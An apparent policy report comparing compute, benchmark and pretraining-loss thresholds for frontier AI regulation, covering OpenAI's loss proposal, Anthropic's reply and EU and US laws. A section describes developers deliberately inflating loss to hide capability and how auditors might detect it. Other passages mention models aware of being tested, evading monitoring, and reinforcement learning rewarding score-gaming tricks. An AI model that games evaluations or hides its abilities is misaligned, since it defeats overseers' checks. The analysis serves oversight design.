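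David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argues that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP is too low. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) compares it with leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times higher. Sacks says the rules would impose costs on small developers that large ones could absorb more easily. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes an October post in which he predicted that Anthropic's draft bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

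Kaplan's figures, published a few days after Sacks's latest remarks, weaken the comparison with 10^27, because most of the year's Claude models were either below the proposed limit or exceeded it by less than a factor of ten. The point about small developers is stronger. Compute budgets for notable models have grown about 4.1x a year, so a company that now trains at 10^24 FLOP and keeps pace with that trend would reach 10^25 in about 20 months, when its models might still be far behind the frontier.

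Whether to raise or lower a compute limit depends on its purpose. A limit meant to cover only the leading developers has to rise with their budgets, by about 69x over three years at 4.1x a year. A limit meant to catch every model above a certain capability has to fall over the same period, by a factor of 27 at the slower rate of algorithmic progress and 216 at the faster one. After three years, the two limits would be at least 1,800 times apart, and a fixed limit would gradually fail at both purposes.

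Lowering the limit is the better correction for a safety margin, because a model that helps someone make a weapon is no less dangerous once the leading developers have moved on to stronger models. Raising the limit makes sense if better safeguards have raised the danger threshold, or if tests have shown that models just above the limit are harmless, but growth in the leading developers' budgets is not evidence of either. The burden of a low limit depends on what it triggers. It is reasonable to require a small company to run a short capability test, but not to maintain security against state-backed thieves.

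Lowering a compute limit to keep up with algorithmic progress would also make it impractical to enforce. To offset three years of progress at 6x a year, a regulator would have to cut a 10^25 FLOP limit to about 4.6 × 10^22. Five of the A100 chips described earlier could do that much computation in a year at full speed. At 3x a year, the limit would fall to 3.7 × 10^23, or about 40 chips for a year. Nobody could monitor every group with that much hardware, and nearly all of their models would be harmless. If small training runs gain as little from new methods as Gundlach and colleagues suggest, the limit would not have to fall this far.

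## Pretraining loss as a measure between compute and capability

A limit on training compute must be corrected repeatedly as algorithms improve, and a limit on test scores needs new tests whenever models outgrow the old ones. Pretraining loss looks like a compromise that avoids both problems. It falls when a developer finds a better pretraining method, even if compute stays the same. It also falls fairly smoothly, without the sudden changes that all-or-nothing scoring produces in test results.

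Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate" as the next token. The tester repeats this for every token in a long text and averages the negative logarithms:

loss = average of −ln(probability of the correct token)

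AI companies also call pretraining loss "log-perplexity". A model that gave every correct token a 40 percent chance would have a loss of 0.92, and raising that chance to 50 percent would lower the loss to 0.69.

Anthropic planned to calculate effective compute from pretraining loss. A developer that sets its margin directly in loss doesn't need a baseline recipe or a fitted exponent to convert loss into compute, so it avoids the large errors that the conversion can introduce. But a fall of 0.05 in loss does not by itself show how much more a model can do.

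### Abilities that appear at a certain loss

Wei and colleagues had linked new abilities to model scale, but Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, linked them to pretraining loss. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain level, and then they improved. That level did not depend on the number of parameters or the amount of training text. They therefore proposed calling an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it.

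Their definition explains why an ability can seem to appear at a particular model size. If developers keep the amount of training text fixed, larger models have lower loss. The ability appears once the number of parameters, N, exceeds

N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

where η is the loss at which the ability appears, L∞ is the loss that would remain however large the model became, and N₀ and α are constants from the fitted curve. A smaller model trained on more text could reach η too, and would then have the same ability.

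A loss threshold suits a safety margin better than a scale threshold, because a limit at η would also cover a developer that reached that loss with a better algorithm. But nobody can read η off the curve for an ability that no model has shown. The ability can also appear abruptly. Du and colleagues found the same thresholds when they used continuous scores, so all-or-nothing scoring does not explain all of them. A developer may be able to forecast when its next model will reach a given loss without knowing what the model will be able to do at that loss.

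### Pachocki's proposal

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's base models (the models after pretraining) and proposed that the industry use loss as a shared measure. *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026) lists the levels he singled out.

| Loss | What Pachocki associated with it |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4: effective step-by-step reasoning, which led to OpenAI's reasoning models |
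| Below 0.8 | Major new abilities in hacking and advanced mathematics |
| About 0.76 | Solutions to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Further major abilities, which he expects but cannot name |

The last row is an extrapolation. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. The table matches capabilities to losses after the fact, and it covers only one company's models.

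*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central paragraph of the proposal. Pachocki expects that as loss approaches 0.70, current auditing methods will work less well and models will become more aware that they are being tested. He wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models and how to look for holes in the safety arguments for them before anyone uses them. He also proposes common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The industry would set further limits and milestones after the first.

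This is an if-then commitment triggered by a number instead of a described danger, so it would apply even if nobody had foreseen the ability that made the next model dangerous. That is its main attraction, but it also leaves the size of the safety margin unknown. A limit of 0.72 is 0.02 away from the window he is worried about, and nobody knows whether the danger begins before, inside or well after that window.

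Pachocki acknowledged four weaknesses of the measure: companies' loss figures are hard to compare, loss is only distantly related to tests that a developer could act on, it misses gains made outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go. The unknown floor matters because the same fall in loss represents more progress when less remains to learn. A developer that reduces its loss from 0.76 to 0.69 has removed 15 percent of the reducible loss if the floor is 0.30, but 44 percent if the floor is 0.60. A safety margin of 0.07 could therefore represent much more or less progress than it appears to.

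### Comparing losses across tokenizers

Loss per token is not comparable between companies, so it cannot be used to set a common limit. Before a model reads a text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, and each company can split it differently. According to *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, GPT-3 used about 50,000 distinct tokens and GPT-4 about 100,000. A tokenizer with more distinct tokens can usually split the same text into fewer, longer tokens, which are each harder to predict.

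Suppose two companies test their models on the same 1,000 bytes of computer code. (A byte is the unit in which a computer stores text, and most characters in code take one.) The first company's tokenizer splits the code into 250 tokens, and its model has a loss of 0.80. The second company's tokenizer produces 320 tokens, and its model has a loss of 0.625.

| | Tokens | Loss per token | Total loss | Loss per byte |
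|---|---|---|---|---|
| First company | 250 | 0.80 | 200 | 0.20 |
| Second company | 320 | 0.625 | 200 | 0.20 |

The two models predict the code equally well, because each assigns the same total probability to it. Under a limit of 0.70 per token, however, the second company would already have broken the limit, while the first could continue training until its loss per byte fell to 0.175. A fair limit has to be set in loss per byte, or another unit that doesn't depend on the tokenizer, and the loss has to be measured on the same text for every model.

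Davidmanheim writes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic's models would look closer to any fixed per-token limit. Several OpenAI employees replied that the company had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for the difference was not hard.

The adjustment doesn't settle which text to use. Each company currently tests on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast two curves fall but not how low they are. Even that comparison depends on the tokenizer. If both models in the example cut their total loss from 200 to 180, the first company would report a fall of 0.08 per token and the second about 0.06. Comparing percentage falls avoids this, since both are 10 percent. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) suggests that a third party could fairly easily assemble a shared dataset.

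### The break in OpenAI's curve

OpenAI published figures for 13 models, measured on a fixed set of text from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. They left an unreleased OpenAI model out of the fit. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR now puts the speed-up at roughly four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend.

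The acceleration is surprising because scaling curves flatten, so steady growth in compute should reduce loss by less and less. It also means that a safety margin set in loss has to be larger. Falling from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken about 2.7 years at the earlier rate but would take less than five months at the later one. In the earlier example, a developer needed ten months to notice a problem, finish testing and install safeguards. To have that much warning before loss reached 0.70, the developer would need a trigger at about 0.72 at the earlier rate and 0.83 at the later one, a level OpenAI's models have already fallen below.

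People disagree about the cause of the new slope. Pretraining research may have become more productive, partly with help from AI, which Pachocki says has begun to contribute ideas for pretraining algorithms. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues instead that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that a model that appeared around March 2026 combined the research from those two years in one successful run. On this account, bigger runs followed quickly because the company had spare computing power. gw calls this the null hypothesis and thinks METR should have discussed it. If gw is right, the new slope reflects catching up, and a developer should not extrapolate it far into the future.

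Part of the break could also be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord raised this possibility and that OpenAI says its test text is small. Mowshowitz doubts that an artefact explains the shape but does not rule it out. Newer models also train on more code, which could lower their loss on OpenAI's code more than it improves them elsewhere.

OpenAI's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o may also have distorted the curve. If the newer tokenizer needed 5 percent fewer tokens and OpenAI did not correct for it, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would have scored 0.96 instead of 0.91. This could have hidden real progress by making the curve before 2026 look too flat. It would not explain the steep fall after February unless the tokenizer changed again.

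The loss of Anthropic's models, measured on different text, also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, which is some evidence that the faster fall isn't an artefact specific to OpenAI. Techkoll reports that METR found the change less clear for Anthropic. METR thinks this may be partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. That pattern fits gw's account, since Anthropic would have had less of a backlog to clear.

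According to Techkoll, neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index accelerated when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster. A research note that METR published on 5 December suggests this may be because models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as longer reasoning before an answer. Progress in this skill can raise test scores while loss barely changes. If OpenAI's models improved mainly in this way before 2026 and mainly in pretraining afterwards, their scores could have risen steadily throughout. METR presents this as a hypothesis and reviewed the note less thoroughly than its research reports.

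The earlier record fits this hypothesis. In a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) on LessWrong, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's scores on the ECI began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Anthropic's scores showed a similar acceleration in late 2025. OpenAI's capability growth therefore sped up more than a year before its pretraining loss began improving faster, so tracking the loss alone would have missed the change.

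### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic answered on 4 December with its own loss curve. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool and welcomed work on shared measures, but listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

First, pretraining loss doesn't capture reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the loss of several OpenAI models beside their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index.

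| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 is stronger evidence against a loss limit, because it had the lowest loss of the four models but scored lower than both o1 and o3. A trigger at a loss of 0.89 would have required testing GPT-4.5 but exempted o3, the more capable model. The Claude Sonnet models described earlier showed the same problem on a smaller scale.

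Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's base models differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. He attributes almost all of the company's progress over that period to post-training and reasoning, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception. A limit set just below GPT-4's pretraining loss might have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed most of the other progress.

These pairs show that loss can miss large differences in capability, but they come from the years when reasoning training was new and its gains were unusually large. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He predicted each model's ECI score from its release date and its loss, adjusted for tokenizer differences. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95 percent interval 4.8 to 9.0), compared with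 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall.

If the result carries over to the leading companies, a limit on loss would roughly halve the rate of progress, so a margin of ten index points would last about 17 months instead of nine. Ivanov treats this as the most a limit could achieve, because developers that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into post-training. He is unsure whether the result applies to closed models. His estimate changed little when he measured loss on code, web pages or miscellaneous text, which makes OpenAI's use of code somewhat less worrying.

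oaoage reports Kaplan's second drawback as the ease of moving the number. Changes in how a developer arranges training, or in the format of the test, can alter a model's loss without a matching change in what it can do.

The third is that a limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which may be the riskier way to make models more capable. Because reinforcement learning rewards a good score, it can also strengthen tricks that earn the score without doing the task. A limit on loss could then slow overall progress while making each gain harder to trust. Kaplan's argument is plausible, but his evidence about loss and index scores does not test it. Testing it would require comparing equally capable models built with different mixtures of pretraining and reinforcement learning.

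Kaplan's alternative is to track several measures together. According to oaoage, these measures would cover overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic would share data with OpenAI and other developers and continue to help outside evaluators audit its work. Kaplan also wrote that the evidence was preliminary and circumstantial, and that there was no reliable science of alignment yet.

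The proposal builds on earlier disclosures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. Anthropic also planned to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. These measures address the dangers more directly than loss does. But they are harder to write into an agreement as a limit than a single number, even a flawed one, because someone has to decide how to combine them and what to do when they conflict. For example, a model might score well on the capability index and still be easy to monitor.

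### Manipulating the number

Developers usually want a low loss, but a developer under a loss limit would want its loss to look high. Larsen and colleagues describe a crude way to do this. A model that never outputs the letter Z gives any token containing it a probability of zero, so its loss on that token, the negative logarithm of the probability, is infinite. One such token in the test text makes the average loss infinite, even if the model is extremely capable.

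Anyone checking the model would notice that, but milder versions could be harder to spot. Suppose a developer makes its model assign a tenth of the proper probability to 5 percent of the test tokens. That adds 0.05 × ln 10, or about 0.115, to the loss, so a model with a true loss of 0.69 would appear to have a loss just above 0.80. A little more training could later remove the handicap.

Larsen and colleagues would have auditors read the pretraining code and inspect the data. Auditors could also train the model briefly to see whether its loss falls suspiciously fast, which would reveal ability that the developer had hidden. Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to catch blatant cases. Cases are less clear when a company has an ordinary reason for a change that also raises the model's loss, such as using an unusual tokenizer or switching from predicting one token at a time to predicting several.

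In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman wrote that a developer could surely raise its model's loss with only trivial harm to the abilities it cared about. Davidmanheim replied that deliberate sabotage was easy but that loss was still harder to game than most plausible measures. A developer can lower its benchmark score by training the model to refuse or by choosing a poor agent program, and neither affects the base model's loss. Loss is probably harder to fake than a test score if an auditor can inspect the training, but not much harder if nobody can.

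### Progress that piles up behind a limit

Even an honest developer could keep looking for better algorithms while a limit stopped it from using them. Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, analysed a simple version of the proposal, in which companies train no model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They concluded that this would help, but less than other ways of slowing development.

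Their main concern is the progress that goes unused during a limit. Suppose a limit lasts a year, during which algorithms become three times as efficient and developers' compute budgets grow 4.1-fold, the average for notable models. When the limit ends, a developer can use both gains at once and train a model with about 12 times the effective compute of its last one. The limit would have replaced gradual growth with a single jump twice the size of Anthropic's old 6x buffer, and safety margins handle such jumps worst.

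A thief or a departing employee could also give the unused algorithms to a developer that never accepted the limit. A company that broke its promise could use them to catch up quickly to where it would have been without the limit. Stein-Perlman expects that if China stole the algorithms, companies observing the limit would probably abandon it.

Larsen and colleagues nevertheless favour the proposal. They point out that almost every way of slowing AI leaves some resource unused that could speed up progress later. If companies move compute from capability research to other work, for example, they can later move it back. This build-up does net harm only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained. The limit also may not end suddenly, because developers could lift it in small steps and run a full round of testing at each one, which would restore the gradual growth that safety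 margins depend on. They would support the proposal much more strongly if it also restricted research on pretraining algorithms, though outsiders can count training runs more easily than they can track new ideas.

The build-up would be somewhat smaller under Pachocki's version because post-training could continue, but this also creates another weakness in the limit. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that post-training alone could turn an existing base model into an AI researcher better than any human. Such a system could help build even more capable models without crossing the loss limit. They see this as a reason to add other restrictions, not to reject the limit.

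Setting a condition for lifting the limit is also difficult. Stein-Perlman argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, or is likely to find out soon. Pachocki's example is a technology, a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, and developers would still have to agree on how well it must work. The limit adds little safety if they set the standard too low, but if nobody can meet the standard, the unused progress keeps growing, along with the temptation to leave.

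### What each company stands to gain or lose

Publishing loss has a competitive downside for both companies. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but wrote that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. Anthropic had been more guarded a month earlier, when it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about Anthropic's research speed. Competitors can learn less from Anthropic's loss curve than from a training method, because the curve shows the company's progress but not how it was achieved.

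机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic's published loss curve runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model had a much lower loss than earlier models and was significantly more capable than Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude model Anthropic had released. A limit set near the current frontier could therefore have stopped Anthropic from continuing a line of models it was already developing.

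OpenAI would benefit from some versions of its own proposal. A limit on loss per token would constrain Anthropic sooner, and any limit on pretraining alone would leave OpenAI free to use the methods behind most of its progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. But OpenAI's loss has been falling faster than Anthropic's relative to its own past, so OpenAI would also give up its fastest recent source of improvement.

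Anthropic's preference for capability measures is not obviously self-serving either. By nostalgebraist's reading of the ECI, Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI and is improving faster, so it would probably reach a capability limit first. Only each company knows its own unreleased models and can judge which measure would constrain them least, which is a good reason to have a third party choose the test text, the unit and the limit. Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki does not say in the post who the third party would be.

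## How laws and company policies combine the two measures

Training compute, test scores and pretraining loss each miss dangers that another measure might catch, so lawmakers and companies usually combine them. In the most common arrangement, a model's training compute determines whether its developer must report to a government and run tests, and the test results determine which safeguards the model needs.

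### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue that cruder measures of risk should trigger less costly and less final duties. Compute is a crude measure, but it is easy to count in advance and easy for outsiders to check, so it suits duties such as notifying a regulator or running an evaluation. Capability tests can justify costlier duties, though a regulator may lack the expertise to check the results. Heim and Koessler also advise regulators not to use effective compute for now, because there is no standard way to calculate it.

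They warn that compute alone should not determine a model's safeguards, so a regulator that requires strong security as a precaution should let the developer relax that security if tests show it is unnecessary. They also think most AI law should not depend on compute at all, because small models can also discriminate against job applicants or infringe copyright.

A compute filter can have its own safety margin. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could set the threshold roughly ten times lower to allow for future improvements in post-training. They estimated in 2024 that the computing for a training run cost about $70 million at 10^26 FLOP and about $7 million at 10^25, so a tenfold margin would extend the rules to developers with a tenth of the budget.

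Without a filter such as a compute threshold, every developer would have to test every new model. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that this would require thousands of evaluations of models that foreseeably pose none of the risks being tested for, and that many startups could not afford the testing.

### Hooker's objections

The best-known critic of compute limits is Sara Hooker, who led the research group Cohere For AI. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she called the existing limits "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

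Part of her case is that small models increasingly beat large ones. In about two years, the average score of the best models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from 39 to 77 percent on a public leaderboard. Llama-3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, even though Falcon used about five times as much training compute by the 6 × N × D formula. The gap in compute is smaller than the roughly 22-fold gap in parameters because Llama trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion.

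Transformer replies that the most capable language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. A compute filter meant to catch the first dangerous model still works if it also catches some large, weak models, but it fails if a small model becomes dangerous first.

Hooker also objects that no government has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over another number, and that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale. Heim and Koessler accept the uncertainty. They say regulators impose these duties because a model might be dangerous, not because they are sure it is, and should move the limit as they learn more. Their argument is a good defence of having a limit, but it doesn't justify either number.

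Hooker's remaining objections concern what to count. A mixture-of-experts model sends each input through only some of its parameters, and early rules did not specify whether to count the training of all the parts. Clearer drafting can solve this problem. Heim and Koessler think the exact counting method matters little while compute budgets grow fourfold a year, and at that rate a 30 percent disagreement equals only about ten weeks of growth. A company could also chain together several models that are each below the limit. Better counting does not solve this problem, because the danger comes from the combined system. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), which summarizes her argument for policymakers, adds that developers might put their effort into staying below a limit instead of reducing risk.

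Hooker also points out that two models can have the same compute count even if only one has had safety training. The two-stage system addresses this objection by following the compute count with tests and a risk assessment. But the second stage can only correct false alarms, because nobody has to test a dangerous model that falls below the compute limit, and the error goes unnoticed.

### The EU's presumption

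The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model can qualify by having capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, so it uses compute as evidence of capability.

The company providing the model must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine companies for breaches since August 2026.

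A company whose model crosses the limit can rebut the presumption by showing that the model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the limit as posing systemic risk, based on criteria that include its capabilities, training data and number of users. Under one criterion, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the European market if at least 10,000 registered business users have access to it.

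The Commission's power to designate models addresses the main weakness of a compute filter, but the Commission can use that power only if it learns what a model can do. For models below 10^25 FLOP, neither the company nor the Commission can tell from a simple count that the extra duties may apply.

The Commission can change the limit through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. Under the AI Act, it must consider better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the limit. Heim and Koessler point out that more efficient hardware does not make a model trained with 10^25 FLOP more dangerous. But it does bring more companies above the limit, which could be a reason to raise it. Heim and Koessler also read the act's comparison with "the most advanced" models as requiring the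 limit to move with the frontier.

### Limits in the United States

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 training operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies training models above it had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the weights and what their safety tests had found. The order did not require companies to run the tests, though Heim and Koessler thought the duty to report results put strong pressure on them to run them. The commerce secretary could change the thresholds without Congress.

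The separate biology limit illustrates another of Hooker's objections. A developer could avoid the limit by keeping biological data just below half of the training data. At least one biological model had already exceeded the limit sixfold without appearing to pose a clearly different risk from its predecessors. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, notes that President Trump revoked the order on taking office in 2025.

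In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill with a compute threshold. He questioned whether rules should depend on a model's cost and computations or on its actual risks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which he had requested, called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and recommended letting policymakers replace the measure as well as update the number.

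California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. All developers of such models must publish a report when they release a new one, and must report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, in a safety framework that they publish and follow. A state department must recommend updates to the law's definitions each year from 2027, but only the legislature can change them.

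New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a narrower test that required both 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs. That version also covered models distilled from one that met the test, if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers to bring it closer to California's. The amended act, due to take effect in January 2027, keeps the 10^26 figure and counts later training toward it, as California's law does. Its main duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million.

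| Rule | Models or developers covered | Main duties | Who can change the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models above 10^25 FLOP by presumption, and others by designation | Notify, evaluate, reduce risks, secure the model, report incidents | European Commission |
| US order of 2023, revoked | Models above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biology | Report plans, security and test results | Commerce secretary |
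| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish reports and report incidents; large developers also need a safety framework | State legislature |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and report incidents | State legislature |

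Congress has several proposals to consider but has not passed a limit of its own. A draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also require twice-yearly audits of leading AI companies (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, could become the first comprehensive federal framework for the most advanced models, according to Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026).

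Stan (2026) reported in September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Their draft would also override state AI laws. If Congress did that without setting its own limit, the country could lose the 10^26 limits in California and New York. Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to start again in the next one.

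### The EU Code's safety margin

The AI Act's compute limit determines which companies must manage systemic risk, but not how much risk is acceptable. The *Code of Practice* (2025) sets out how to decide what level is acceptable. Independent experts drafted this voluntary document for the Commission, and companies can follow it to help show that they comply with the act.

Measure 4.1 of the Code requires a company to define risk tiers for the main dangers, such as help with biological weapons or hacking. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, though they can also take account of estimates of risk or a model's tendencies. At least one tier must be above the level the model has reached. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies choose how much risk to accept, but that setting the tiers in advance prevents them from adjusting their tolerance just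 before a release. Companies can still revise their framework if they record what changed and why.

When a company decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must include a safety margin. The Code gives no number, but the margin must be appropriate for the risk and allow for several uncertainties:

- The model may become more capable after the assessment.
- Tests may have drawn out too little of its ability, or similar assessments may have been inaccurate in the past.
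- Someone may get around the safeguards or switch them off.

The Code's requirement is broader than the earlier margin formula, K × g^(d + s) × E. The formula allows for growth and weak tests, but assumes that a safeguard works completely once installed. Under the Code, a company that relies on a filter to block questions about weapons must also allow for users who get past it. Since the Code sets no minimum margin, two companies could assess equally capable models and reach opposite conclusions.

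Companies must carry out a full assessment before release and repeat it if they have reason to doubt its conclusion. For their most capable models on the market, they must normally update it at least every six months. Between full assessments, they run lighter tests, which can be automated, at trigger points that they choose and justify. The trigger points can depend on time, training compute, the stage of development, who has access, the compute a model uses to answer, or the tools it can use. For example, a company could test each time training compute quadruples and again when it first connects the model to the internet. A worrying result may lead to a broader or full assessment.

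The Code also requires companies to estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, with their reasons. A company that expects to reach the next tier in 5 to 14 months and needs 8 months to build the safeguards should start now, because it could reach that tier before the safeguards are ready.

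A company need not follow the Code's security commitment for a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model.

The European Commission says it will review the Code at least every two years. At the growth rates used earlier, a fixed numerical margin could be outdated in well under two years.

### Benchmark limits with a compute forecast

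METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are behind the leading ones, reverses the usual order. Stricter measures begin when a model's capability scores are high enough, and the developer uses compute to help predict when that will happen.

The developer sets maximum scores on inexpensive benchmarks for general ability, biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI research. METR leaves the numbers blank but recommends setting the limits for dangerous skills well below the scores of human experts and leading models from early 2024. On BioLP-Bench, a test of biology lab protocols, experts averaged 38.4 percent and GPT-4o scored 20 percent, so the limit would be well below 20 percent.

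The light rules apply only while a model scores below every limit and has had no special training on biological or chemical data. Otherwise, the stricter measures apply. This is cautious, but each additional limit makes a false alarm more likely. A harmless model with an independent 5 percent chance of exceeding each of eight limits would have a 34 percent chance of triggering the stricter measures.

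To forecast when its models will reach the limit, the developer fits a curve to their scores and training compute. Suppose its models score 6 percent on BioLP-Bench at 10^23 FLOP and 12 percent at 10^24, and its limit is 15 percent. If each tenfold increase in compute adds six percentage points, the developer will reach the limit at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and can prepare before starting a run of that size. A better algorithm or a sudden rise in the score would make it reach the limit sooner. Under the template, the developer therefore discusses its scores and forecasts with an outside auditor every three to six months.

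Once a model passes a limit, the developer carries out a full evaluation. It repeats the evaluation after a 4x increase in effective compute and at least every six months, much like Anthropic's former rule. Before training a leading model further, it must also write a safety case, an argument that the next increase will not take the model past a danger threshold without the necessary safeguards, and have a third party approve it. If the developer can't confirm within four weeks of starting the evaluation that its security is adequate, it must halt development of its most advanced models.

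Under the template, the developer also publishes the scores below which it is confident that a model is not dangerous, and its best estimate of how a dangerous model would score. The gap between them is the capability margin in test points, which are difficult to interpret. METR cautions that the template's stricter measures may not be adequate for companies building the most advanced models. METR (2025) later published a template based mainly on the EU Code, with a section for estimating when models will reach higher tiers.

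### Limits based on spending or rank

Some laws also set limits in money, as New York's original bill did. A spending limit is a good guide to whether a developer can afford to run tests but a poor guide to what its model can do, and it goes out of date even faster than a compute limit. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. They cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, so after 4.2 years the same sum would buy about 5.7 × 10^26. If algorithms also improved 3x a year, the effective compute behind a $100 million training run would grow about 400-fold over the same period. A revenue limit could miss a startup that has few customers but enough investment to train a leading model.

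A fixed compute limit covers more models each year as training budgets grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. That could overwhelm a small regulator. Hooker therefore proposes a relative limit that would direct scrutiny to the top 5 to 10 percent of models on an index combining compute with other measures of risk. She compares it with the EU's poverty line, which is 60 percent of median income and so rises with wages.

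Heim and Koessler describe a simpler version, a compute limit set at one-tenth of the largest training run. If the largest run used 10^27 FLOP, the limit would be 10^26 and would cover a model trained with 2 × 10^26. If a competitor then trained a model with 3 × 10^27, the limit would rise to 3 × 10^26, and the first model would no longer be covered even though it was no less dangerous. A limit set relative to other models can keep a regulator's workload steady and its attention on the newest models, but it cannot maintain a fixed safety margin. Hooker's version would also require test results, which are not available before training.

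### "Either" and "both"

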